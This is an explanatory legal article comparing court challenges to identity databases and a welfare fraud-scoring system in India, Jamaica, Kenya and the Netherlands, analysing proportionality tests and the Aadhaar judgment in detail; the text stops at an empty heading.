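# Court challenges to government identity databases and welfare algorithms: Jamaica, India, Kenya and the Netherlands

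## The four systems and what the courts decided

Between September 2018 and October 2021, courts in India, Jamaica, Kenya and the Netherlands ruled on whether the state could lawfully run a large system of personal data. India's Aadhaar, Jamaica's National Identification System (NIDS) and Kenya's Huduma Namba (Swahili for "service number") are identity databases, which let officials establish who a person is. The Dutch system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or "system risk indication"), searched existing government files for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud.

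Courts stopped a system outright only in Jamaica and the Netherlands. The Indian court upheld most of Aadhaar but cut back some of its uses. In Kenya, the High Court let Huduma Namba proceed on conditions in January 2020, then blocked the system's identity card in October 2021 until the government had assessed the risks to people's data.

### Identity databases and fraud scoring

To enrol in an identity database, a resident gives an official or a contractor biographical details, such as name, date of birth and address, and biometric data, such as fingerprints, iris scans and face images. The agency in charge stores the record and assigns a unique number, which normally belongs to that person for good. Jamaica's Act required the number to be random and permanent, and prohibited reassigning it even after its holder's death.

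The next step, authentication, uses the register to check who someone is, for example when they collect a food subsidy. In India the office paying the benefit sends the person's Aadhaar number and a fresh biometric reading to the central database, which returns a yes or a no. In *Justice K. S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) v. Union of India* (2018), the majority of the Supreme Court of India accepted that the agency running the database learns which device sent the request, but not where the person is or what the check is for.

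A fraud-scoring system needs no enrolment because it works on data the government already holds. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court described how the Dutch system, SyRI, worked. Public bodies gave their files to the Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that acted as data processor. The foundation linked the files, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and checked the result against a risk model, a set of predetermined indicators of possible fraud. It then decoded the flagged records and passed them to analysts at the social affairs inspectorate, who decided which ones to examine more closely. For those, the minister issued a "risk report", a finding that a person or company was worth investigating. The government kept the report for up to two years and did not notify its subject, who could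 find out only by asking.

When an identity database fails to recognise someone who is entitled to a benefit, that person at least knows the check failed. But a risk model can put an honest person under investigation without them ever learning why, or even that a model was involved.

Identity databases and scoring systems are not entirely separate, though, because a single number on every government file makes the files easy to link, and a scoring system needs linked files. In *Julian J Robinson v The Attorney General of Jamaica* (2019), Chief Justice Bryan Sykes of the Supreme Court of Jamaica warned that the Jamaican number would over time connect all government databases and make profiling possible. His warning was about what the law allowed, as the case did not involve any actual scoring of people. Of the four systems, only SyRI was built to score people.

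### The four systems

**Aadhaar.** The Unique Identification Authority of India ran the programme from 2009, without a governing statute until Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in 2016. The authority collected names, dates of birth, addresses, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Enrolment was officially voluntary, but the Supreme Court of India acknowledged that it became compulsory in effect for anyone who wanted state benefits. The court challenge began with a petition in 2012. In August 2017, nine judges ruled on a preliminary question, holding unanimously that India's constitution protects privacy (Tomlinson, 2017, *Case Law, India*). Five judges then considered Aadhaar itself. By the time they ruled in September 2018, the system was in daily use and served hundreds of millions of people.

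**NIDS.** Jamaica's parliament passed the National Identification and Registration Act on 21 November 2017, with 268 amendments and the opposition absent, according to The Gleaner's *NIDS Timeline* (2019). The Inter-American Development Bank approved a US$68 million loan for it a few weeks later. The Act required all citizens, and anyone who had lived legally in the country for six months of the year, to enrol, and made it a crime to refuse without a reasonable excuse. They had to provide a face image, fingerprints, eye colour and, if adults, a signature. The new authority could also take iris or retina scans, vein patterns and blood type, but not DNA. The governor-general had signed the Act, but it was not yet in force when the case reached court because the government was still preparing a data protection law and other rules. The claimant, Julian Robinson, was an opposition member of parliament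 who said he supported a national identification system but objected to this one.

**Huduma Namba.** The Kenyan government wanted a central population register, formally the National Integrated Identity Management System, to serve as the "single source of truth" about identity. It created the register by amending an older registration law, with effect from 18 January 2019, as Citizenship Rights in Africa Initiative's *Kenya* (2020) records. The amendment covered DNA and GPS coordinates as well as more common biometric data. Officials began collecting data across the country in March 2019, eight months before Kenya had a data protection act in force. When the court ruled in January 2020, the state held the data but had not yet launched the Huduma Card. The interior minister announced the card that November, and the Katiba Institute, which litigates on Kenya's constitution, challenged it in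 court with Yash Pal Ghai.

**SyRI.** The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment ran SyRI at the request of municipalities, the tax administration, benefit agencies and other public bodies. Officials were already matching data in 2005, when a project called Waterproof compared the water consumption of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with their declared living arrangements. Legislation in force from 2014 gave SyRI a statutory basis and listed 17 categories of usable data, including debts, pensions, housing and education. SyRI was still in legal force when The Hague District Court ruled, but it had seen little use. The court listed five projects since 2015, several aimed at particular neighbourhoods in Rotterdam, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel. Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports in *SyRI risk profiling* that Rotterdam and several other municipalities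 had already stopped using it in 2019.

### What judicial review is

Judicial review is a court's power to decide whether a law or government act complies with higher law, usually a constitution, and to refuse to give it effect if it does not. Kenyan lawyers also use the term more narrowly for a procedure for challenging administrative decisions. The Huduma Namba litigation involved both. The 2020 case concerned whether legislation complied with the constitution. In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), a judge of the High Court of Kenya considered whether a minister's decision to launch a card complied with the country's data protection act.

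The power to strike down laws varies by country. India's Supreme Court is the country's highest court, while Jamaica's is a trial-level court whose decisions can be appealed, but three of its judges could void an entire Act after a three-day hearing. Jamaica's charter of rights also lets people sue over a right that is "likely to be contravened", so Robinson could challenge a law before anyone had applied it.

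Dutch judges formally have less power to review legislation, because Article 120 of the Dutch constitution forbids them to decide whether an act of parliament is constitutional. Article 10 protects privacy, and the legislature had checked the SyRI bill against it, but no court could check the Act against it afterwards. However, Articles 93 and 94 require courts to apply treaty provisions that bind everyone, even where a statute conflicts with them. The claimants therefore relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence, and the Hague District Court tested the SyRI legislation against that article.

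The Dutch court could not annul the Act. Instead, it ruled that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the successful claimants and the people whose interests they represent. This restriction probably made little practical difference, since Privacy First acts for all citizens of the Netherlands.

### What a court can order

An interim order temporarily pauses or limits a system until the court reaches a final decision. In Kenya's High Court, the usual term is conservatory order. The court issued an interim judgment and order on 1 April 2019, ten months before it decided the main case.

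A court can strike down a law, declaring all or part of it void or without legal effect. A less drastic option is to read down a provision, which means keeping it but giving it a narrower meaning that fits the constitution. The Supreme Court of India did both to section 57 of the Aadhaar Act, which allowed the use of Aadhaar numbers to establish identity "for any purpose". The court read that phrase down to purposes backed by a law, and struck down the part that let companies and individuals demand authentication based on a contract.

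When only some provisions of a law are unlawful, a court can remove them and leave the rest in force, which is called severance. The Indian court did this, and so in effect did the Dutch court, which left in place a neighbouring section on general data exchange between agencies. The Jamaican judges declined to sever. Jamaicans for Justice's *NIDS struck down!* (2019) quotes the chief justice as explaining that, without the offending provisions, "what was left in the NIDS Act could not stand".

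The table sets the cases side by side. Kenya has two rows because its courts ruled at two different stages.

| System | Claim | Ruling | Stage at the ruling | People enrolled or scored by then | Order | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar, India | 2012 | 26 September 2018 | In daily use | Hundreds of millions | Most of the Act valid; some provisions void, others read down; no halt | In operation |
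| NIDS, Jamaica | 8 May 2018 | 12 April 2019 | Act passed, not in force | None | Entire Act void | Replacement Act dating from 2021 |
| Huduma Namba, Kenya | 2019 | 30 January 2020 | Data collection under way since March 2019, card not launched | Mass enrolment across the country | DNA and GPS provisions void; scheme free to proceed once a regulatory framework was in place | Maisha Namba has taken its place |
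| Huduma Card, Kenya | 2020 | 14 October 2021 | Rollout announced in November 2020 | The same enrolled population | Rollout decision quashed; impact assessment required first | Maisha card has taken its place |
| SyRI, Netherlands | 27 March 2018 | 5 February 2020 | In legal force, little used | People covered by five projects | SyRI provisions without binding effect | No longer in use |

Courts stopped Jamaica's system before it had enrolled anybody and the Netherlands' after it had run in a handful of places. India's court left largely intact a system on which hundreds of millions of people already relied. Four countries are too few to show that courts are more willing to stop a system before it is widely used, and the cases differ in much besides timing. The judges applied different constitutional and treaty law to systems with different purposes, and they did not always agree. The Indian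 bench split four to one, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's *Justice K.S. Puttaswamy (Retd.) and another versus Union of India and others*.

Both Kenyan orders allowed the government to continue with the national digital ID if it met certain conditions. The 2020 judgment voided the DNA and GPS provisions, but the government could otherwise proceed once it had an adequate regulatory framework, according to the University of Melbourne's summary of *Nubian Rights Forum & 2 others v Attorney General & 6 others*. The 2021 order required the state to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks of a data system and how to reduce them, before it processed the data and issued cards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *How the Kenyan High Court (temporarily) struck down the national digital ID* accordingly describes the effect as temporary.

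Jamaica and Kenya both later introduced another scheme. *The National Identification and Registration Act, 2021* (Parliament of Jamaica, 2021) again provides for a national identification system and an authority to run it. Kenya's successor scheme is Maisha Namba, which the State Department for Immigration described in *Issuance of Maisha Card IDs* (2024) as a lifelong registration number with a new identity card. *Kenya targets December rollout of digital birth registration across SHA hospitals* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that, by October 2026, the government was planning to extend electronic birth notification to more hospitals by December and to link birth registration to the Maisha numbers.

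## The legal test: how a court weighs a data system against a right

The judges who reached these different results all used a test called proportionality, except in the 2021 Kenyan ruling, which was based on a statute. Rights such as privacy are rarely absolute. A state has to know who its pensioners are, for example, and no court would call every pension file a violation. So a judge first asks whether a system limits a right. If it does, the judge uses proportionality to decide whether the state has a good enough reason.

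### The steps

The full test has five steps, and a measure has to pass all of them.

1. Basis in law: the power to limit the right comes from a law, not from an official's decision alone.
2. Legitimate aim: the purpose is one that can justify limiting a right, such as preventing fraud.
3. Rational connection: the measure is capable of achieving that aim.
4. Least restrictive means: no milder measure would do the job.
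5. Balance: the benefit is worth the harm to the right.

A measure can pass every other step and still fail the balance step. Suppose the only sure way to catch people who falsely claim to live alone is to put a camera in every claimant's home. The aim is legitimate, the cameras would work, and nothing milder would work as well. A court would still reject them because the harm would far outweigh the money saved.

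### Three versions of the test

The best-known version comes from *R v Oakes* (1986), a Supreme Court of Canada case about a law that treated anyone caught with an illegal drug as a trafficker unless they proved otherwise. Chief Justice Brian Dickson's test requires a "pressing and substantial" aim, and the worse the harm to the right, the more important the aim has to be. Dickson accepted that stopping trafficking was important enough to limit a right, but the law failed the "rational connection" requirement because having a small amount of a drug does not show that a person means to sell it.

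The Supreme Court of Jamaica adopted this test for the country's 2011 charter of rights, which allows only limits that are "demonstrably justified in a free and democratic society". The Canadian charter has the same phrase but also requires limits to be "reasonable". Justice David Batts, who sat with Chief Justice Sykes, thought the word's absence from Jamaica's charter made no difference, because an unreasonable limit could not be demonstrably justified.

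Indian judges had to settle whether a right to privacy existed before they could test anything against it. The constitution does not mention privacy, and the government relied on two early Supreme Court decisions against such a right, one of them by eight judges in 1954. EFF, a US digital rights group, reports that the government also called privacy elitist and too vague to define, and argued that later decisions recognising it did not count because smaller benches had made them. In 2017, nine judges recognised the right, deriving it mainly from Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty, and overruled the two early decisions on that point.

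Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, writing for four of the nine judges, set three requirements for any limit on privacy: legality, a legitimate aim and proportionality. He also held, as Tomlinson notes, that the government would need to establish a robust data protection regime.

This threefold test is less strict than it appears. In the passages that the Supreme Court of Jamaica reproduces, Chandrachud describes proportionality mainly as a rational link between aim and means, and does not separately require the least restrictive means. He also wrote that judges should not second-guess the legislature's choice of aim unless it was manifestly arbitrary. All nine judges recognised the right, but they disagreed about how hard it should be to limit. Justice S. K. Kaul wanted further requirements, including procedural safeguards against abuse, while Justice Chelameswar would have reserved the strictest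 scrutiny for certain privacy claims.

The five judges who decided the Aadhaar case a year later used a fuller test, which rules out a measure if a less restrictive but equally effective alternative exists. Requiring the alternative to be equally effective favors the state. If a milder scheme would stop only 90% of the fraud that a compulsory ID number would stop, the compulsory number passes that step, and the judges have to weigh the remaining 10% against the added restriction on the right. A judge who thinks 90% is enough to meet the aim could strike down the compulsory number before reaching that balancing step.

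In Europe the test comes from Article 8(2) of the European Convention on Human Rights. An interference with private life must be "in accordance with the law", serve one of the aims the article lists, such as preventing crime or protecting the country's economic well-being, and be "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights considers a measure "necessary" if it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate. In *S and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), the court found that the state had not struck a "fair balance" between public and private interests when police kept the fingerprints and DNA of unconvicted suspects. The Hague District Court also asked whether SyRI struck a fair balance.

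| Step | *Oakes*, Canada (1986) | India's privacy ruling (2017) | Article 8(2), European Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis in law | "Prescribed by law" | Legality | "In accordance with the law" |
| Legitimate aim | Pressing and substantial | Any state aim that is not manifestly arbitrary | One of the listed aims |
| Rational connection | Careful design to achieve the aim | Rational link between aim and means | "Relevant and sufficient" reasons |
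| Least restrictive means | As little harm to the right as possible | No separate step | Part of "necessary in a democratic society" |
| Balance | Harm in proportion to the aim's importance | Intrusion in proportion to the law's purpose | "Fair balance" |

These differences in wording affect the outcome much less than who has to prove what and how far the judges trust the legislature. Batts thought that India's fuller test would have produced the same result in Jamaica as *Oakes* did. Chandrachud, who dissented in the Aadhaar case, applied the same test as the majority and reached the opposite conclusion.

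### The burden of justification

The claimant must first show that the law limits a right. In Jamaica, the wording of an Act can be enough. The state must then justify the limit. Sykes held that it must do so on the balance of probabilities, but near the top of that range, close to the proof judges require for a finding of fraud. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the claimant wins, whereas in an ordinary civil case the claimant would lose.

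Jamaica's attorney general argued that courts must presume an Act of Parliament to be constitutional. Sykes replied that the presumption lasts only until the claimant has shown a limit on a right. He drew on Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, who argues partly from principle and partly from the fact that the government holds the research and cabinet papers behind a law, while the citizen often does not know what to ask for. Because of this imbalance in information, Sykes held that the state has a duty of candour, meaning it must put all the relevant information before the court.

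A case from Mauritius shows what happens when the challenger bears the burden of proof. A Mr Madhewoo challenged a law that required citizens to give fingerprints for an identity card. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Mauritius held that he had to prove the law was not reasonably justifiable, and he lost on that point. The Privy Council in London, which hears final appeals from Mauritius, upheld the decision. The Mauritian judges did, however, find the safeguards for the stored prints inadequate. The Supreme Court of Jamaica observed that neither court had asked whether parliament considered a milder way to enforce enrolment than criminal penalties. Because the burden was on Madhewoo, the government's silence on that question did not count against it.

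Dickson wanted evidence of what would happen with and without the limit, and of what alternatives the legislators had when they chose it. Some points are too obvious to need much proof, such as the seriousness of drug trafficking in *Oakes*.

Jamaica's government submitted written evidence from one official in the prime minister's office. She said that many school-leavers aged 15 to 18 could not get work because they could not prove their identity, but she gave no figures. Sykes wondered how their schools had identified them for the previous ten years. The official also cited a survey of 1,050 people, in Jamaica and abroad, that had found a positive view of national identification. There was no evidence of how the researchers had chosen the respondents, and Sykes pointed out that if people liked the scheme, the government had little need to prosecute them for not joining it.

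He contrasted this with the Aadhaar case, where the Indian government had produced evidence that only 15 of every 100 rupees reached the intended recipients. That figure is good evidence of a serious problem, and so of a legitimate aim, but weaker evidence of a rational connection, because a fingerprint check cannot recover money lost before it reaches the counter.

### How far judges should defer

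Canadian judges soon relaxed the *Oakes* test. In *Irwin Toy v Quebec* (1989), a case about advertising to children, the Supreme Court of Canada deferred more to legislatures on social and economic policy. Justice Beverley McLachlin took a middle position in 1995, when the court struck down a federal ban on tobacco advertising. She wrote that judges should not void a law merely because they can think of a milder one, but that they must still require the government to prove its case.

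The US Supreme Court does not require the least intrusive means when it reviews searches. One reason it gives is that judges looking back at a decision "can almost always imagine some alternative means". In Europe, the Strasbourg court leaves national authorities a "margin of appreciation", a range within which it accepts their judgment. The margin is narrow where a measure touches intimate matters and wider where European states disagree about what is at stake.

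Lord Hoffmann made the democratic argument in *Matadeen v Pointu* (1998), a Privy Council appeal about school examinations in Mauritius. Everyone agrees that the law should treat people alike unless there is a valid reason not to. He wrote that the difficulty is who decides whether a reason is valid, and that elected representatives "have some claim to decide for themselves" on questions of social policy.

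In the Supreme Court of Jamaica, Sykes rejected deference in all these forms. Jamaica's charter forbids Parliament to infringe rights without justification and lets anyone affected go to court, so he asked which institution other than the courts could decide whether Parliament had complied. He followed the legal scholar Guy Davidov in arguing that legislators are not experts in most of what they legislate on, and that judges can also listen to experts and then decide. Judges already handle cases on medical negligence, patents and financial derivatives. Sykes also feared that small concessions would accumulate until the intrusion was normal and the right was the exception. He did not accept that strict review takes policy away from elected bodies, because a legislature that loses can pass a better law.

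Much of this is convincing. Hoffmann was interpreting a constitution that did not give the courts a general principle of equality to enforce, whereas Jamaica's charter expressly guarantees equality before the law. But a court can have the last word on whether a law is valid and still give some weight to the legislature's view, as McLachlin did. Davidov's argument also covers only part of the problem. Judges can understand evidence about how much fraud there is, but how much fraud would justify fingerprinting a whole population is a value judgment that no expert can settle for them.

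Sykes was less careful with the European doctrine. He said it rested on a consensus among European Union states, but the passage he quoted refers to the Council of Europe, a larger body, and treats consensus as one factor among several. He could have made the better argument that the margin exists largely because an international court supervises dozens of countries from a distance, which a Jamaican court reviewing a Jamaican law does not do.

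A state can still lose when judges defer to it. The United Kingdom lost *Marper*, and Canada lost its tobacco advertising ban, even though the judges accepted some version of deference. Deference also makes sense only if the legislature has actually considered the right and the alternatives. Davidov sees no justification for it where a government was indifferent to the infringement, because the court then has no considered judgment to respect.

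### A worked example: no number, no service

Section 41 of Jamaica's 2017 Act required public bodies to ask registered people for their national identity number or card when supplying goods or services, and required those people to comply. The only exceptions were for disasters, public emergencies and threats to health or life. The attorney general argued that a single identifier would simplify access to services and that its compulsory use was essential.

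The rule clearly limits privacy if people must give their fingerprints to get a number and each use of the number leaves a record that officials can link to other records. The Supreme Court of Jamaica also found that section 41 limited the right to equality, because visitors could identify themselves with a passport, while Jamaicans with passports still had to produce the number.

The rule probably passes the test of having a basis in law, because it is in an Act of Parliament. It would fail if a ministry had imposed it by circular. Vague drafting could still cause trouble. Sykes noted that the Act did not define "goods and services", which left it unclear whether someone without a number could lose a pension.

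Preventing fraud and getting services to the right people are legitimate aims that any court would accept. A strict court would want to know how many people claim twice or use a dead person's papers, while a deferential court would accept a government policy paper that describes the problem.

**Rational connection.** A unique number can help detect someone who claims the same benefit under two names, but not someone who gives her real name and lies about her income. It is useless for services where the customer's identity doesn't matter. A deferential court would accept the general link between identification and fraud prevention. A strict court would examine each service separately, and might uphold the rule for cash benefits but not for library books. It would also ask why visitors are exempt if accurate identification matters so much. Batts called the different treatment of visitors arbitrary.

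**Least restrictive means.** The strict and deferential courts disagree at this step. Public bodies could accept a passport or driving licence instead, or demand the number only for benefits with a known fraud problem. A strict court would expect the government to show why each alternative would fail, and would strike the rule down if the government had no evidence that anyone had considered them. A deferential court would accept that the alternatives have drawbacks, since clerks would have to check several kinds of document and some forgeries would get through. It would conclude that Parliament could reasonably prefer a single number.

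**Balance.** If the rule passes the earlier steps, the result depends on whose position the judges consider. Most people already have a number and may wait less, so the burden on them is slight. Someone who refuses to enrol, or whose fingerprints the scanner cannot read, could lose a pension. Under *Oakes*, only a correspondingly important aim can justify a harm that severe, and faster service would not be enough.

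Sykes objected to section 41 mainly because it made no exception for people who could reliably prove their identity in another way. Adding the words "or other reliable proof of identity" would have met most of the Jamaican court's objection to the demand for ID at the counter, though not its objection to linking files. The Indian majority upheld compulsory Aadhaar for welfare benefits on the understanding that anyone whose fingerprint check failed could prove their identity by other means.

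## Review after deployment: India's Aadhaar

The majority reached that understanding after six years of litigation, when the system had already been enrolling people for eight years. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, and Pravesh Khanna brought the first petition, arguing that Aadhaar violated the privacy of the whole population. After the Aadhaar Act gave the scheme a statutory basis, they filed a second petition challenging the Act, which the court heard with about thirty connected cases.

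### The interim orders

Enrolment began in September 2010 and reached 100 million people within a year. Even an immediate halt in 2012 would have come after the programme had enrolled more people than live in most countries.

The judges let Aadhaar continue but tried to keep it voluntary until they could rule. In September 2013 they ordered that nobody should suffer for lack of an Aadhaar card, even where some authority had made it compulsory. In March 2014, in a dispute about police access to the database, the Supreme Court of India barred the agency from passing on anyone's biometric data without written consent. It also told all authorities to change their forms so that no eligible person would be "deprived of any service for want of Aadhaar number". In August 2015 the court limited the number's use to food rations and cooking fuel. That October it added the rural jobs programme, pensions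 and two other schemes, with use of the number still voluntary.

The August 2015 hearing also produced the referral that led to the 2017 privacy ruling, so the main case stalled for two years while enrolment continued. Privacy International's *Initial analysis of Indian Supreme Court decision on Aadhaar* dates the billionth enrolment to April 2016. The Act came into force only that July, according to the petitioners' dates as recorded by the Supreme Court of India. Enrolment had reached almost 1.1 billion when the judges ruled.

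The government complied poorly with the interim orders, although the court never held it in contempt. The petitioners complained that central and state governments kept issuing notifications that made Aadhaar compulsory for benefits. The Supreme Court of India's published copy of Chandrachud's dissent opens with a list of cases that includes seven contempt petitions, at least one from each year from 2014 to 2018.

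Justice A. K. Sikri, who wrote the main opinion, dealt with the complaint in three paragraphs. He reasoned that the orders predated the Aadhaar Act, and that section 7 of the Act then allowed the government to demand the number from people claiming benefits, so notifications under section 7 did not, "technically speaking", breach the orders. He added that the government should have asked the court for clarification first, and that judges expect more fairness from a state than from other litigants.

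This answer covers only what the government did under section 7. It does not justify anything officials did in 2014 or 2015, before section 7 existed. A SIM card is not a welfare benefit, so the answer also does not cover the March 2017 circular in which the telecommunications department told phone companies to re-verify every existing subscriber through Aadhaar.

The government defended the circular by citing a Supreme Court order of February 2017 in a different case. The judges there had recorded the government's statement that it was introducing Aadhaar checks for phone users, and closed the case. The department then described the government's own statement as a direction from the court, even though other orders of the same court still required Aadhaar to be voluntary. Sikri rejected the argument because nobody in the earlier case had raised privacy.

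Such an order is hard to enforce. A court can check whether enrolment centres have closed, but whether Aadhaar is voluntary depends on what clerks demand at a great many counters. Someone who needs a ration that day is unlikely to cite an interim order.

### What the court upheld and what it removed

Sikri wrote for himself, Chief Justice Dipak Misra and Justice A. M. Khanwilkar. Justice Ashok Bhushan wrote a separate opinion agreeing with most of the result, although he would have left the disclosure rules in section 33 unchanged. Chandrachud would have struck down the whole Act.

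| Measure | Majority's decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number as a condition of welfare benefits (section 7) | Valid | Benefits reach the people entitled to them at a small cost to privacy |
| Compulsory link to income-tax numbers | Valid | Exposes people who hold several tax numbers |
| Compulsory link to bank accounts | Void | Disproportionate, with no study of how money launderers operate |
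| Compulsory link to mobile phone numbers | Void | No law behind it, and disproportionate |
| Private companies' use under a contract (part of section 57) | Void | A contract is not a law |
| Disclosure for national security on a joint secretary's authority (section 33(2)) | Void, but Parliament may re-enact it | Needs a more senior official and preferably a judge |
| Five-year archive of authentication logs | Void, with a limit of six months | No reason to keep them longer |

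The majority also narrowed section 7 by holding that "benefits" meant welfare schemes for deprived groups, paid for from the Consolidated Fund of India, the central government's main account. A retired civil servant's pension did not count, because the pensioner had earned it. Neither schools admitting pupils nor national examination bodies could demand the number. Children needed a parent's consent to enrol and could leave the system as adults. These limits mattered in practice because, according to the petitioners, the government had already applied section 7 to almost 139 subsidies, services and benefits. Privacy International notes that Chandrachud counted 252 schemes.

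Sikri urged the government to pass a strong data protection law, but he set no deadline and did not make the Act's validity depend on it.

### The majority's reasoning

Sikri weighed two parts of the same person's dignity, her control over her own data and her standard of living, whereas privacy cases usually weigh one person's interest against the public's. He did so because the person who gives the fingerprints is also the person who is supposed to get the food. Indian courts had made adequate food a constitutional right, and corruption was keeping it from poor people. He denied that a state may take away someone's liberty because it feeds her, but he thought Aadhaar took away very little liberty, since the law barred the agency from collecting caste, religion, income or medical history.

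His best argument was that Aadhaar could prevent duplicate identities. One person can hold several ration cards or tax numbers under different names. If she tries to enrol in Aadhaar twice, the system should match her fingerprints and irises to the first record and reject the second enrolment. A passport or ration card offers no such check, so he concluded that no less intrusive measure would work as well.

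The government supported this with evidence of large-scale theft. Auditors reported 19.3 million bogus ration cards in 13 states in 2000. In 2005, the Planning Commission estimated that 16.67% of subsidised grain was lost through "ghost" cards, issued in the names of people who did not exist. A check for duplicates could plausibly stop that sort of fraud.

Aadhaar would do less to stop other frauds in the same evidence. A study of the rural jobs programme found people who had worked for one day but were recorded as working 33, and those running the scheme kept the wages for the other 32. A fingerprint check would have confirmed that these workers were real. A 2012 cost-benefit study estimated losses in that programme at about 12%. It assumed, without measuring, that paying wages through Aadhaar-linked accounts would save 5 percentage points, and it expected automated attendance records to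 save the other 7.

The government's evidence also showed that four states had used ordinary audits to eliminate 3.7 million ineligible or fake ration cards between July 2006 and July 2010, before anyone had enrolled in Aadhaar. This does not prove that audits are as effective as Aadhaar, since a corrupt official can create new fake beneficiaries as fast as auditors remove old ones. But a strict court would have expected the government to explain why this milder method was not enough.

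Sikri did not pursue the point. On welfare, he noted that even the petitioners could not suggest a less restrictive method when the court repeatedly asked for one. On bank accounts, he held that the state had not met its burden, because banks already had other ways to identify customers and nobody had studied which accounts launderers use. So the government lost on bank accounts because it lacked evidence about alternatives, while on welfare the same lack of evidence counted largely against the petitioners.

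Deference to Parliament is one possible explanation. The compulsory links that the majority upheld, for welfare and income tax, were backed by an Act, while those it rejected, for banks and phones, came from the executive. But Sikri did not give this as his reason for treating the burden differently, and the majority also voided parts of sections 33 and 57, which Parliament had passed.

### Chandrachud's dissent

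Chandrachud accepted that getting benefits to the right people was a legitimate aim, but said the state had not shown why this required anyone to give up privacy. He reasoned that if the constitution protects both food and privacy, the government cannot make a person trade one for the other unless the two are incompatible, and he found no proof that they were.

In his argument about dignity, Sikri weighed a hungry person's privacy against her food, but she faces that choice only because the government attached a condition to the food. In the 2017 privacy ruling, Chandrachud had rejected the idea that poor people need economic welfare and have no use for civil and political rights. He said governments had used that idea to justify terrible abuses, and he quoted the passage in his dissent. He argued that people need civil rights partly so they can question how the state runs its welfare schemes.

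The two judges also disagreed about what the authentication logs reveal. Sikri relied on a presentation by the agency's chief executive and concluded that building a profile of someone from the central database would be "very difficult", because the agency does not learn the purpose of a check. Chandrachud replied that the agency does learn which organisation asked, and that a series of requests reveals a good deal about a person's life and could be used to predict her choices or influence her vote. Chandrachud is more convincing here, because the purpose of a request from a hospital or a ration shop is usually clear. The majority's six-month limit on keeping the logs reduces the danger but does not remove it.

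He also objected that no independent body supervised the agency, which ran the database. Sikri himself, explaining why the agency needed public money, wrote that its tasks included enrolling and authenticating people, inspecting and prosecuting. Under section 47, a court could take up an offence under the Act only if the agency complained, so a victim of a data leak had to rely on the agency to complain even though it might have caused the leak. The majority recommended an amendment to let victims complain.

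The judges agreed on the result for phones, but Chandrachud would also have ordered companies to delete subscribers' biometric data and Aadhaar details within two weeks.

### The money bill

Chandrachud also objected that the Aadhaar bill did not qualify as a money bill, which would have invalidated the Act even if it had respected privacy. An Indian bill normally needs the approval of both houses of Parliament. For a money bill, the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, can only recommend changes within 14 days, and the lower house, the Lok Sabha, can ignore them. The government lacked a majority in the upper house in 2016 and passed the Aadhaar bill as a money bill. An earlier identity bill had started in the Rajya Sabha in 2010, which a money bill cannot do.

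Article 110 of the constitution defines a money bill as one that contains "only provisions" on a list of financial subjects, such as taxes and spending from the Consolidated Fund, or on matters incidental to them. The petitioners conceded that section 7 had the elements of a money bill, since it deals with benefits paid from the fund. Sikri called it the core of the Act and treated everything else, including the agency and the enrolment process, as a means of carrying it out. Section 57 was the hardest to fit within the definition because it let private companies use the number for purposes unrelated to public spending. Sikri answered that it was incidental too, and that the court had struck down part of it anyway.

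Chandrachud started from the word "only". He argued that a provision must be incidental to one of the subjects on the list, not just to the rest of the bill. Otherwise a government could attach almost anything to one clause about spending. He doubted that even section 7 qualified, because it charged no new spending to the fund and merely set a condition for receiving money the fund already provided. The Act's main purpose was to create a national identity system, with its own authority, data rules and criminal offences. Since a bill either is or is not a money bill, a court could not save it by removing the offending parts. He called the procedure a "fraud on the Constitution". Much of the coverage led with that phrase, which appears in The Hindu's *Highlights of the Aadhaar verdict*.

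The majority has a fair practical point, because a spending law usually needs some administrative machinery and a very strict reading would leave few money bills. But it cannot rely on having struck down part of section 57, because the bill must be judged by what it contained when the Speaker of the Lok Sabha certified it in 2016. The upper house then lost its chance to amend the bill, and a court cannot restore that chance two years later by deleting a clause.

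In *Rojer Mathew v South Indian Bank* (2019), a different five-judge bench found that the Aadhaar majority had not properly explained the effect of the word "only". It referred the question to seven judges but did not suspend the Aadhaar Act. In January 2021 the court refused by four to one to review the Aadhaar judgment. Chandrachud dissented again, saying the court should wait for the larger bench's decision.

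### What the failure rate left out

The petitioners argued that fingerprint checks would wrongly turn people away. Manual work and old age wear fingerprints down, and children's prints change as they grow. The agency claimed that its biometrics were 99.76% accurate, and both sides used a failure rate of 0.232%. The petitioners calculated that this meant 2.76 million people.

Sikri replied that abandoning Aadhaar would hurt the other 99.76%. The attorney general had also assured the court that nobody would lose a benefit because a check had failed, and an agency circular of October 2017 was to the same effect. The petitioners had produced field research on people who had gone without benefits, but the government disputed it, and Sikri would not strike down an Act on studies that nobody had tested in court. Bhushan saw no evidence on the record that more people were missing out than before.

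The argument about the 99.76% depends on the assumption that these people would get nothing without Aadhaar. But most of the schemes were older than Aadhaar and had used other documents. Without Aadhaar, theft might have risen again, which is a real harm, but people whose ration shops accepted their old cards again would not have been excluded.

The failure rate is also less reassuring than it looks. Elsewhere in the judgment, Sikri cited a 2012 study for the agency that found fingerprints could authenticate 98.13% of the population. The remaining 1.87% would be about 20 million of the people enrolled by 2018, although iris scans would help some of them and the equipment has improved since. If 0.232% is the chance that any single check fails, and failures are random, someone who collects rations every month would have roughly a 2.7% chance of at least one failure in a year. But failures are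 not random, because the same worn fingers tend to fail repeatedly.

A more serious problem is that the failure rate counts only people who reach a scanner. Global Voices' *Despite proven flaws, India's biometric ID scheme was upheld* (2018) describes the death in September 2017 of Santoshi, an 11-year-old girl in the eastern state of Jharkhand. Activists said that she starved after her family lost its food ration because its ration card was not linked to Aadhaar, while the state government disputed the cause of death. In the activists' account, no scanner had misread a fingerprint. If officials remove a family from the ration list, its fingerprints are never checked, so the failure rate does not include it, and an assurance about failed checks does not obviously protect it.

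### The Jharkhand experiment

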